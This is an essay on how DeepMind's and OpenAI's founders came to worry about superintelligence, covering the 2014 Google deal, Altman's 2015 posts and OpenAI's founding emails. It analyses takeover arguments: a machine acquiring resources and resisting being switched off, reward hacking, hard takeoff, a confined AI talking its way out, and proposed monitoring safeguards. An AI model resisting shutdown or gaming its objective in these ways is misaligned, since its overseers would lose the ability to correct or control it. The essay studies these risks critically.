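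Hassabis's refusal of Musk supports this reading. Of the three bidders, Musk was the most openly afraid of AI, so a founder who put safety above everything else might have favoured him, but Hassabis rejected him because he lacked computing power. Hassabis may have had other doubts, since Musk would have been a single, very powerful owner, and *Book review* notes that Mallaby's biography contains little about why DeepMind refused the bid. Computing power explains much less about the refusal of Facebook, which had large data centres. Zuckerberg would not accept the conditions, and Hassabis did not think he took AI seriously. Both reasons could have been decisive, but if Hassabis went to Zuckerberg only to put pressure on Google, he may never have intended to take Facebook's money.

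The conditions also benefited the founders, who sold the company to Google but kept a say, through the board, over its most valuable future product. Any founder reluctant to hand over his company would like such an arrangement, whether or not he feared a superintelligence. According to the Times investigation, the founders believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. If so, they would have wanted control for the sake of safety, but people who simply enjoyed being in charge could have written much the same contract.

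Two parts of the deal, the outsiders on the board and the ban on military use, are easier to explain if the founders were worried about what the technology might do than if they wanted only to keep control. Outsiders might have overruled them, and keeping control did not require turning away military customers. The outsiders are weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody has published how the board's votes were divided, and three founders with a few sympathetic experts might have won every vote. The military ban cost DeepMind little in 2014, when it had nothing to sell to an army, but it closed off a future source of income that Google eventually decided it wanted.

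*Book review* reports that Suleyman, the progressive activist among the three founders, was the most eager for the board. The board is therefore good evidence that the company's leaders wanted some protection against the misuse of AI, but less direct evidence that Legg's fear of extinction drove the negotiations. The clause on AGI points more towards Legg's concern, since an owner can misuse AI long before it matches people at everything.

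### Whether Google had to be persuaded

Don Harrison, who negotiated for Google and had no reason to flatter DeepMind, called the structure "a huge problem". The founders probably gave up something to get the board, even if Facebook's bid was never a real option, because they could have used the same bargaining power to seek a higher price or a larger budget. But Harrison would presumably have objected to any seller who wanted to keep control of the main asset after taking the money, so his complaint shows that the condition mattered to Google, not why the founders wanted it.

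Patrick Pichette, Google's finance chief at the time, has said that the company's leaders already shared the worry about AI. If he is right, the story that a small laboratory forced an indifferent Google to accept an ethics board is at least exaggerated. The founders would also have given up less to get the board, because a buyer who agrees with a demand doesn't ask for much in exchange.

Pichette's account and Harrison's can both be true. An executive may worry about powerful AI and still refuse to let a panel outside his control decide what happens to it, particularly if he trusts his own company to act responsibly. In that case, the founders would have had to push Google to accept a binding contract, but not to care about the risk. Page, however, may not have shared their concern. ABS News Service reports that at a party in July 2015 he told Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one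 day compete for resources and the best would win, and called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans. If Page already thought this way in 2013, he didn't share Legg's fear, even if his colleagues did. Pichette was also looking back after AI had become Google's central business, when it suited the company to appear to have been thoughtful from the beginning.

Most of the other testimony has the same weakness, since Harrison, Suleyman and Hassabis were all participants and their accounts became public years later. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis extensively for the biography. The 2014 documents confirm less but are harder to dismiss. Efrati's report shows that a board was part of the deal and that Google had bested Facebook in the competition for DeepMind. It was published when few people outside the field cared about AI risk and none of the founders had a reputation for foresight to protect.

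Those early documents also show that Google bought DeepMind before the ethics board was in place. 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* reports that MIT Technology Review profiled Hassabis later in 2014 and found him still working on the board. By then, he and his co-founders had given up their shares and could no longer choose another buyer.

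## Altman's 2015 blog posts on superhuman machine intelligence

Fear of superintelligence reached the newspapers in the year after Google bought DeepMind. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. In a review, Brundage (2015) explains that Bostrom describes how somebody might build a superintelligence, argues that the outcome is likely to be catastrophic if the builders take no special care, and examines strategies for avoiding that outcome.

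Musk recommended Bostrom's book to his followers in August 2014 and called AI potentially "more dangerous than nukes", according to Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*. In October he told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI was probably the biggest existential threat. He also said he was increasingly inclined to want regulatory oversight, perhaps at the national and international level, according to the University of Georgia AI Institute's *Newsletter 2015*. In December, Stephen Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", according to BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. The Georgia institute credits Musk with setting off the flurry of articles, while MIT Technology Review's *No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI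 is a Threat to Humanity* (2016) traces the headlines largely to Bostrom. Both may be right, since Musk was recommending Bostrom's book.

### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico in early January 2015, then released an open letter. By 11 January the letter had over 70 signers, including all three founders of DeepMind, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. AI Magazine later printed the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and listed its earliest signers in the order they signed. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman are sixth, seventh and eighth. Musk appears further down, as does Sutskever, who was still at Google. Altman, Amodei and Brockman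 are not among the early signers listed, but nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time the magazine went to press, and any of the three could have signed later.

The signers wrote that AI might help eradicate disease and poverty, and they asked for research on making AI systems "do what we want them to do" while avoiding "potential pitfalls". They did not mention extinction. The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signers of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes both Hassabis and LeCun, who accused Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture eight years later. A researcher could sign such a letter without believing that AI endangered humanity, so the signatures of DeepMind's founders are much weaker evidence of their beliefs than Legg's 2011 interview.

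*January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) announced that Musk had given the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Bill Gates also voiced worry around the same time, and Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* complained of "growing hysteria" and printed replies from researchers. When Altman joined in, Dataconomy ran the headline *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015).

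Because so many famous people were already worried, a warning in early 2015 is weaker evidence of independent conviction than one from 2009, when Legg risked looking like a crank by giving his Halloween lecture. Altman was agreeing with Musk, Hawking and Gates, whom people in his business admired. He could still have been sincere, because people usually learn about remote dangers from books and from each other. But he may have been following fashion, which is a much less likely explanation for Legg's lecture.

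### The software revolution

*The Software Revolution*, published in February, was Altman's first post of the year on the subject, though it dealt mostly with other effects of software. He argued that software would destroy jobs, concentrate wealth and put great power in the hands of small groups. He thought the atomic bomb had taught people the wrong lesson about dangerous technology. Enriching uranium takes so much energy that only nations could afford to make a bomb, whereas a small laboratory could probably already design a terrible disease. He wrote that a few hundred people with laptops in an office building might be enough to create an AI able to end human life.

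Altman rejected both banning the knowledge and stopping progress. He wanted governments to "legislate sensible safeguards", and he wanted well-meaning people to keep a technological lead over bad ones, so that a good AI might stop a bad one. A commenter on LessWrong, under *YC President Sam Altman The Software Revolution*, welcomed the attention but called the strategy inadequate, and thought that Altman's language suited botnets (networks of hijacked computers) better than AGI. The criticism is fair, since the post is mainly about the threat of a malicious person with a powerful tool. Later that month, Altman described a different threat, in which the machine itself causes the catastrophe even if nobody intends it.

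### The argument of part 1

Altman (2015) opened *Machine intelligence, part 1* by calling superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought other disasters were more certain to happen, such as an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before it kills, but he doubted that they would kill everybody. His ranking therefore reflects how complete the destruction would be as well as how likely it is. He gave no probability, whereas Legg had offered a range of figures for badly built AI.

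Altman then argued that a machine indifferent to people could wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without any ill will. This idea is central to Bostrom's case. Bostrom argued that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have almost any final goal, so intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness.

Altman then explained why so many goals would be dangerous. Most goals, he wrote, could make use of resources that people are using, and a machine might find it easier to preserve itself if there were no people. A machine built to prove as many theorems as possible could prove more with more computers, which need electricity and land, and would prove none if its owners switched it off. It would therefore have a reason to acquire resources and to resist being switched off, though nobody gave it either goal. Bostrom developed this argument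 at length, but the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who signed the open letter, had made it in 2008. In the post, Altman called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject.

He based his next premise on his time as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, where he learned that programs often achieve their "fitness function", the quantity they try to maximise, in ways nobody predicted. Researchers now call it reward hacking when a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. For instance, a program rewarded for finishing a race in the shortest time might find a way to reset the clock. The premise implies that giving a machine a harmless goal would not be enough to ensure safety. If designers cannot reliably predict what a program will do with a simple goal, they cannot safely assume that a far more capable program will do what they intended.

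These three steps fit together well. The points Altman added to them are weaker, beginning with the one about evolution. He expected that someone would eventually give a program the goal of surviving and reproducing, and he wrote that humans "may go away" if they are no longer the fittest species. But a program whose designers choose its objective is not a species competing to leave offspring. Many goals lead to self-preservation, as the theorem prover example shows, but fewer lead to reproduction. Scientific American later printed the psychologist Steven Pinker's objection that such stories project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. This objection weakens Altman's remarks on evolution much more than the argument about resources, which doesn't require the machine to seek dominance.

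Altman also suggested that superhuman machine intelligence might explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations if there are so many planets. One of his four favourite explanations was that intelligent species always build machines that destroy them, and that the machines then hide "for some reason". He had to add that they hide because we would otherwise expect to see them. The explanation gives no independent support to his warning.

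His claim about speed is more important, because a sudden jump in ability would leave no time to correct mistakes. He wrote that machine intelligence progresses as a "double exponential function" and might look slow before rising very steeply. He reasoned partly that programs and computing power both improve exponentially. But two exponentials multiplied together make only a faster exponential. If programs become twice as efficient and chips twice as fast every two years, their combined power doubles every year for as long as both trends last.

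A curve of progress goes vertical only if its doubling time shrinks. If a machine improved its own design so well that each doubling took half as long as the last, first twelve months, then six, then three, any number of doublings would take less than 24 months in total. Altman said that self-improving software would improve itself at an exponential rate, but he offered no evidence that its doubling time would shrink. Legg had thought in 2011 that self-improvement might run into diminishing returns. Altman conceded that the change might be so gradual that people would barely notice it.

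In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued that the risk depended on how fast AI improved. He thought slow progress would probably produce many machines of similar ability, which people could adjust until they behaved, so the main worry would be who controlled them. Bostrom feared a "hard takeoff", in which a machine about as smart as a cow could become vastly more capable within a month. Several popular objections to the warnings assume slow progress. Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, asked whether people wouldn't notice the machines taking over and turn them off, which assumes they would have time to do so.

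Altman's final premise was that it was "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to agree that superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) would be very dangerous and then ignore it because it was far off. He admitted that most people in the field thought SMI was many years away, and that the past 40 years had brought little progress on learning and creativity. But he thought nobody understood human intelligence well enough to be confident. Some neuroscientists suspected that the brain runs a single general algorithm, in which case researchers might be "one algorithm away", though they might also be completely off track. He had no strong opinion on whether SMI would take ten years or a hundred.

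Andrew Ng took the opposite view, comparing the worry to one about overpopulation on Mars when nobody has yet set foot there. He and Altman disagree mainly about whether early work would help, and less about dates. An overcrowded Mars would give people decades to respond, and engineers would understand the problem better once they had a colony to study. A sudden takeoff might not give them that time. Altman's last premise is therefore convincing only if preparing for SMI takes a long time or if the final stage could be quick. The possibility of a quick final stage was the least supported part of his post.

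Altman returned to the timing in a footnote to the second post, where he assumed that the human brain has 100 trillion synapses and that neurons fire five times a second. That makes 500 trillion signals a second. The fastest supercomputer of early 2015 performed more than 30,000 trillion operations a second, which was fast enough if a signal takes one operation but not if it takes a hundred or more. Altman did not do this calculation, but his method resembles Legg's in 2009 and also leaves algorithms as the main uncertainty. He was impressed by programs that captioned photographs and by one that learned video games from the screen alone, as DeepMind's did.

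### Five proposals and a new agency

Altman had planned to write only about what to do, but the people who read his drafts convinced him to explain first why anyone should worry. The second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, appeared the next week, at the start of March. In it he asked the US government and all other governments to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. He wrote that he generally found technology over-regulated, but that he was making an exception because the survival of humanity was at stake. He thought the US government had lost the technology industry's trust, so a new agency would have to do the regulating.

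He hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because much would depend on the first SMI. He did not say who the good guys were or how an agency would recognise them. Ranking several well-meaning laboratories that each think they should be first is much harder than identifying a terrorist. The rules would have to cover both malicious people who use machine intelligence to attack targets such as financial markets or air traffic control, and accidents in which an SMI behaves unpredictably.

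Altman first proposed a system for observing progress. Regulators would look around the world for groups that were training a powerful machine intelligence or already getting help from one. They would also monitor companies working on superhuman machine intelligence, and these companies would periodically show what their systems could do without having to disclose how they did it. This is a modest demand, since a company's methods are usually the secret it most wants to keep. But a regulator who sees only a demonstration may learn little about why a system behaves as it does, and nothing about abilities its makers have missed.

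The second proposal was for safeguards against accidents. Beyond some checkpoint, the law could require developers to work only on computers not connected to any network, have a person approve each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. Altman was "not very optimistic" that any of this would prevent more than accidental errors, because people would always be the weak link. He cited the AI-in-a-box thought experiments, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. He wanted intensive research on safeguards to start immediately and thought it almost entirely separate from the existing work on making AI more capable. Unlike Legg's doubts about safety work without a concrete design, Altman's view gave a laboratory no reason to build first, though he was helping to found one within the year.

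Altman's third proposal, a set of operating rules for the first SMI, is the strangest. The machine must cause no direct or indirect harm to humanity, it must detect any other SMI under development but do nothing about it, and it must otherwise have no effect on the world. Altman took the ban on harm from Isaac Asimov's "zeroth law" of robotics but left out the part that forbids a robot to let humanity come to harm through inaction. A machine that detected a dangerous rival and did nothing would break that part. The omission makes his rules safer, because a duty to prevent all harm could justify almost any intervention. They are also incompatible with the hope in his February post that a good AI could stop a bad one, since the first SMI could at most raise an alarm. The rules would not cover a second SMI, and Altman admitted that nobody knew how to implement any of them.

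His fourth proposal was to give a lot of research funding to groups that complied, especially those working on safety. His fifth was a longer-term framework for living safely and happily with SMI, and he thought the most optimistic version might be some kind of merger of humans and machines. He gave no details and wrote that nobody had to work it out yet.

Altman expected the regulations to work partly because a well-funded group would probably build SMI, and most venture firms and large companies do not want to break major laws. In February he had imagined a few hundred people with laptops, whom a regulator would have much more trouble finding. He also answered the objection that regulation would let another country build SMI first, arguing that a little regulation was unlikely to outweigh the "huge head start" of US companies. But the objection becomes stronger as the rules become stricter,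 and his own doubts about the safeguards suggest that light rules would not be enough. He wanted protection with "minimal drag on innovation" but did not explain how much drag might be justified to ensure that humanity survives.

In February Altman had written that making dangerous knowledge illegal would not work, but in March he cited a precedent for something similar, the US government's classification of SILEX, a privately developed method of enriching uranium with lasers. He may have meant only that governments had treated private research as a threat to human life before. He thought a good outcome from SMI was possible but "not the default case", which is close to Bostrom's conclusion.

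Altman ends the post by thanking seven people who read drafts of both parts, "especially Dario". Dario Amodei, then still at Baidu, had evidently put more into the drafts than the others, but Altman does not say which points he contributed or whether he agreed with the result. Altman also thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), and Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was studying the risks of AI. Both had thought about the subject for some time. Others on the list, such as Patrick Collison, the head of Stripe, came from Altman's own business world.

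### "Great companies"

Many readers evidently found the whole subject absurd, and Altman replied in *Technology predictions* with a list of failed forecasts. He quoted experts who had dismissed space travel and nuclear power, and ended with the opinion that superhuman machine intelligence is "prima facie ridiculous", which he attributed to "Many otherwise smart people, 2015". The list shows that experts can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not that they usually are, because he picked only failures. In one of them, smart people expected too much from a new technology too soon, forecasting that bitcoin would reach $10,000 by the end of 2014.

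His best-known remark of the year came in June at a conference held by Airbnb, one of Y Combinator's most successful investments. Weinberger (2015), in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*, reported him as saying that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies". TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world* gives a longer version, in which the companies use "serious machine learning", and treats the line as a joke. It does sound like one, but the first half agrees with what he had written seriously in February and March, and the second half fairly described how his firm made its money.

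In the same interview Altman said that if he were Barack Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion of public money to research on AI safety. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, noted that this was four orders of magnitude larger than the Future of Life Institute's grant programme. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and of Bostrom's institute at about $1 million each, so the sum was about 50,000 times their combined annual budgets. Nobody could have spent it quickly on so small a field. His off-the-cuff answer shows how large he thought the problem was, or at least how large he wanted it to sound.

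He also told the audience that he had recently invested in a company doing "AI safety research", though Weinberger's report does not name the company or give the amount. In the same interview he said people fear nuclear reactors more than coal plants, which do more harm, because they react to "theatrical extreme risk" and overlook dull, steady risks. Critics of warnings about extinction similarly complain that a spectacular threat distracts from ordinary ones. Altman presumably saw AI differently because he thought its extreme outcome was likely and a nuclear meltdown was not.

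### What an investor could gain

Altman had no AI laboratory in early 2015, so some of the motives critics ascribed to him in 2023 do not apply to these posts. He had no AI product to advertise and no rival laboratory that regulation could burden. His firm had nothing obvious to gain from a law that would scare venture investors away from careless AI companies. But the posts could still raise his standing, particularly with Musk, who had already called AI the greatest threat and suggested regulation. Musk later claimed that Altman had echoed his fears to win him over. Their views were similar, but that could also be because both men admired the same book.

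It therefore matters when Altman first thought of starting a laboratory. In *My path to OpenAI*, Brockman recalls that a week or two before he left Stripe in 2015, Altman told him that Y Combinator had been thinking about "spinning up an AI lab". By late May Altman was emailing Musk about the idea. This puts the plan within about three months of the posts and before the joke about great companies, but neither the posts nor Brockman's account shows when Altman first had the idea. If he already had a laboratory in mind in March, he was partly asking for help with his own project when he called for speeding up the good guys and funding groups that complied. If the idea came later, the posts may have helped persuade him of it.

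The posts did not require Altman to give up money, speed or control. He set aside his usual dislike of regulation and risked some ridicule from readers who thought SMI absurd, but the rules he proposed would slow innovation only minimally and would bind companies only at some future checkpoint. He also put money into safety research, but as an investment, and investors expect to get their money back. Altman did not yet have a company in the industry he wanted to limit, whereas DeepMind's founders had asked for a binding limit on the buyer of their own company a year earlier.

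The care Altman took over the posts is somewhat better evidence of sincerity. He had people who knew the subject read his drafts, wrote an extra post because their reactions showed it was needed, and admitted that he doubted his own safeguards. Someone who wanted only attention could have stopped at the warning. The admission also made his proposals less persuasive, which is some evidence that he wasn't just trying to sell them, though it could have made him seem more trustworthy.

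In December 2015, less than ten months after he called SMI probably the greatest threat to humanity, Altman helped announce a laboratory that intended to build AI. One of his premises explains how he could do both. If the first SMI will matter enormously and nobody can be sure of preventing it, a person who trusts his own intentions has a reason to try to build it before someone worse does. That conclusion would also suit an ambitious person. Legg had worried in 2011 that wider alarm about AI would set companies and governments racing each other, and Altman's posts contain both the alarm and a reason to join the race. In 2023 he called for a new agency again, this time in front of senators, when his own company would have been among the first it licensed.

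## The founding of OpenAI in private emails, 2015 to early 2016

About twelve weeks after his second post on superhuman machine intelligence, Altman emailed Musk to propose an AI laboratory. Over the next seven months the two men and their future colleagues worked out by email who would control it, what it would publish and how it would handle dangerous technology. Because they were not writing for the public, the emails are a useful check on what they said openly, though Altman may have tailored his to Musk, whose money and name he wanted.

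### How the emails became public

The emails are public because the founders fell out and Musk sued OpenAI. OpenAI released some of them in March 2024 in response to his first lawsuit. AFP's *Elon Musk suing OpenAI, Altman again* (2024) reported that he withdrew that suit and filed a similar one in federal court in California in August. His lawyers' filings added many more emails, OpenAI released another batch in December, and more documents became public as exhibits at the trial in Oakland in April and May 2026. Each side chose material that supported its case. Musk was trying to prove that Altman had promised him a charity, while OpenAI argued that he had been open to a business.

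Musk's August 2024 complaint accused Altman and others of having "intentionally courted and deceived" him by preying on his fear of AI, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk sues OpenAI*. Nayak and Metz (2024) reported that OpenAI called Musk's account "revisionist history". Musk dropped his fraud claims on the eve of the trial, so no jury considered the accusation of deceit. Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) reported that this left two of his 26 claims. These were that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by abandoning OpenAI's founding mission, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves.

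On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and said she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). The verdict was only about whether Musk sued in time, so it does not settle what Altman believed or promised in 2015.

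Musk announced that he would appeal, and The Decoder (2026) quoted him as saying that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. He could not appeal immediately because his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are still pending, so the case has no final judgment. On 19 May he asked the judge for a separate judgment on the part he had lost. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal analysis written some time after 10 August that cites the court's docket, the judge had not granted his request and he had not filed a notice of appeal. Musk's company xAI has already filed an appeal, but in a different lawsuit about trade secrets (IBTimes Australia, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026).

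### Altman's proposal to Musk

On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking a lot about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and thought he could recruit many of the 50 or so best people. The technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, but the staff would get start-up-like pay if the project succeeded. He added that they would obviously comply with all regulation and aggressively support it. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

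Altman didn't explain in his email to Musk why anybody would want to stop AI. He didn't need to, since he had called it a threat to humanity's existence on his blog and Musk had said much the same to newspapers. The only specific danger he mentioned was that Google might develop it first. Musk had also wanted DeepMind when Google bought it sixteen months earlier, so Altman was appealing to a rivalry as well as a fear.

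Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. He wanted the laboratory to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", so that many people would have powerful AI rather than a single company. He thought this distributed future was the safest. He also wrote that safety should be a "first-class requirement". He wanted to start with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View.

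Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, a board of five would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. DeepMind's founders had tried to limit what an outside owner could do with an AGI. Altman's plan would have limited the researchers, since he didn't want the person running their team to sit on the board, but it gave nobody the power to limit the board itself.

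Altman's plan for paying the researchers showed more thought about safety. They would receive a salary and shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so that any fortune they made would be "uncorrelated to what they build". A researcher who owns shares in an AI laboratory loses money if the laboratory holds back a dangerous system, and Altman thought his plan would remove some of this conflict of interest. OpenAI faced the problem again when it began giving its staff equity in 2019.

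Altman closed with a plan for "the regulation letter", which the two men had evidently already discussed. He wanted to publish it once the laboratory was under way, with a message that founding the laboratory had made him think about what constraints the world needed. He was happy to leave Musk off as a signer, and suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

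Altman had asked governments to regulate in March, but in June he was planning to make the next request after the new laboratory had launched. The laboratory would therefore exist before its founders asked anyone to restrain laboratories. There is a good reason for that order, because a call for rules carries more weight from somebody the rules would bind. Waiting a few months would also have made little difference if superintelligence was many years away. But Altman had already drafted the explanation he would give the public, and it left out that he had planned the order in advance.

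*Book excerpt* (Hao, 2025), the opening of the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, describes a private dinner that summer to which Altman had invited a group of men, with Musk arriving late. On November 20, Altman wrote to Musk that the two of them and Sutskever would sit on the board of a nonprofit, provisionally called YC AI, and would elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

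This proposed clause is the most concrete safety measure in the early emails. It would have bound the founders' own staff, and the published emails show no sign that Musk had asked Altman to propose it. But it covered only release, and by the argument in Altman's own blog posts, a superintelligence could be dangerous before anyone decided to release it. The founders would also have been judging themselves, since three of them would have picked the two outsiders. The emails of the following months don't establish whether the clause went into the final bylaws.

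Musk's reply ignored the clause. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of Y Combinator, and he thought that combining Y Combinator stock with a nonprofit salary muddied people's incentives. It would probably be better, he wrote, to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary American company with shareholders and a charity beside it. He suggested this three weeks before the launch. Musk later sued OpenAI for ceasing to be a charity, but he had not suggested that the company should take over the charity's work.

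### The announcement of December 2015

Brockman told Musk on 22 November that OpenAI's announcement should above all appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire. He wanted to shift the discussion "towards being about humanity winning" instead of any one company, and he thought this was also the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk wanted the general public on their side as well. He thought the planned figure of $100 million looked hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, so he proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever others did not give.

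On 8 December Musk sent Altman a draft of the opening paragraphs, commenting that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. Altman sent back a shorter version. Both drafts promise to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, free of any obligation to make money, and both say that AI should extend individual human wills, but neither mentions danger. If Musk and Altman had been using fear of AI to promote themselves, they probably would have mentioned danger in the paragraphs they expected the press to quote.

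OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December. That morning Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join, and he asked Musk whether he could raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He said the recruits were in high spirits and joking that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

Musk and Altman explained the project to the technology journalist Steven Levy in an interview that Alexander quoted at length on Slate Star Codex a few days later. Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a small number. Altman expected OpenAI's systems to surpass human intelligence, but said they would be open source and that all of the group's work would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and hold the bad ones in check, and that many AIs would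 likewise hold the bad ones in check. He thought the worse danger was a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it.

Altman's unqualified promise to Levy went further than the plans in his private emails. In June he had told Musk that they would keep discussing what to open-source and what not to, and three weeks before the launch he had proposed a rule for withholding dangerous technology. He may have been simplifying for the interview.

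### Alexander's objection

Alexander thought Levy's question about Dr. Evil was the wrong one, because anyone who could reliably make a superintelligence do what he wanted, even for evil purposes, would already have solved the hardest part of the problem. He compared Dr. Good, who understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and tests his for as long as it takes, with Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first and doesn't worry. Testing takes years, so Dr. Amoral would win any fair race. Alexander saw hope only if the best researchers joined Dr. Good and gave him a long lead. If Dr. Good publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the tests, so openness lets the most careless person with enough computers determine how fast AI is developed.

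The objection depends on AI being hard to control, and Alexander argued that it would be. His example was Google Maps, which still occasionally directed someone over a cliff after years of work by Google's best engineers. Google could fix the program, but a machine more capable than its makers might not let them correct it.

He then looked for a situation in which openness would be worth the risk. If AI improved slowly, a company that monopolised it would resemble Microsoft with Windows, and competitors or governments could deal with it. If AI improved so fast that its owner could overpower a government, either nobody could control it or a malicious person could, and in both cases publishing the design would be a mistake. His argument is weakest on concentrated power, which he takes too lightly. He was prepared to accept Google ruling the world as a lesser evil, but many people would consider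 a permanent dictatorship a catastrophe, and Musk seems to have feared something like it.

On 2 January 2016 an acquaintance whose name the published version omits sent Musk the post, warning that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied the same morning. He summarised the objection without disputing it: if progress is sudden and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build an unsafe one. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". In the meantime, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup".

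Sutskever's email is the best private evidence of concern in this group of documents. He had already joined, he was discussing how a catastrophe might happen, and he admitted a selfish reason for the openness that his colleagues were publicly presenting as a principle. People who are trying to look good rarely admit such things. But his answer assumes that a laboratory will see the critical moment coming in time to become less open, and it might not if there is a sudden leap, the case that worried Alexander.

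In March 2016 a fact-checker for Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research, and Brockman drafted an answer for Musk to approve. He wrote that giving everything away was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He did not mention recruitment as a reason for sharing research.

### Whether Altman echoed Musk

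A cynic can accept that these men discussed the danger in private and still doubt Altman's sincerity, because he was confiding in the donor he most needed. Musk's complaint directly alleges that Altman learned what Musk feared and repeated it back to him. Musk had warned of the danger in public four months before Altman did so on his blog.

Hao argued on Democracy Now! that Altman could not match Google's money or head start, so he used a nonprofit with a noble mission to attract researchers and public goodwill. She told Big Think that she once thought OpenAI began well and went wrong later, but now thinks Musk and Altman had an "egotistical motive" from the start, because they disliked Google's dominance of AI and wanted to dominate it themselves. Her account therefore doesn't support Musk's picture of himself as the victim.

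The emails count against Musk's charge in several ways. Altman's first email was the obvious place to play on Musk's fear, but it contains less about catastrophe than his public posts. Altman also proposed the nonprofit in that email. When Musk commented on the structure in November, he preferred to put an ordinary company at the centre, so a nonprofit would have been a poor way to lure him. Musk also took a large part in the work, rewriting the announcement and setting the $1 billion figure, and he agreed in one word when Sutskever explained that the openness was temporary. Altman and Musk both admired Bostrom's book, which could explain their similar wording.

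None of this proves that Altman was sincere. He was asking Musk for money and help with recruiting, and he would have written much the same emails whether he already shared Musk's fears or was only imitating them. To know which, we would need to see what he wrote in the same months to people who thought the danger was nonsense and had nothing to give him.

Hao's claim about recruitment is better supported, because the founders said it themselves. Musk called attracting talent the whole point of the announcement, Brockman thought that talk of humanity winning would build the institution, and Sutskever defended openness as a way to recruit. But a mission attracts people only if they care about it, and OpenAI's first researchers gave up a good deal of money. In February 2016 Brockman listed the founding team's salary as $275,000, with a small share in Y Combinator's stock. One of them had received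 a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. The researchers made this sacrifice, not Altman, and they may have come for the colleagues or the freedom to publish as much as for safety.

### Building it first

Altman's reasoning in May 2015 has lasted longer than any other part of the plan. He worried that AI was dangerous and decided to build it, a conclusion that depends on four premises: that somebody will build it whatever anyone does, that it matters a great deal who is first, that the new laboratory would do better than whoever would otherwise win, and that its entry would not make the race much more dangerous. Altman stated the first and clearly assumed the second and third, but he did not discuss the fourth.

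The first premise is easy to accept in a weak form, since a lasting worldwide ban on a technology that needs only computers would be very hard to enforce. But the weak form doesn't support the conclusion, because people who cannot stop AI forever may still be able to delay it, and ten more years of safety research could matter more than which company builds it first. Altman himself had written in March that regulators should slow some developers down. Hao disputes the premise itself. Wink (2025), reviewing her book, quotes her conclusion that everything OpenAI did was "the opposite of inevitable", and a Chinese researcher told her that nobody outside Silicon Valley would have received over $1 billion without a clear purpose. Her case is strong for the huge spending that followed years later, but weaker for 2015, when Google already owned DeepMind and Facebook was competing for the same researchers.

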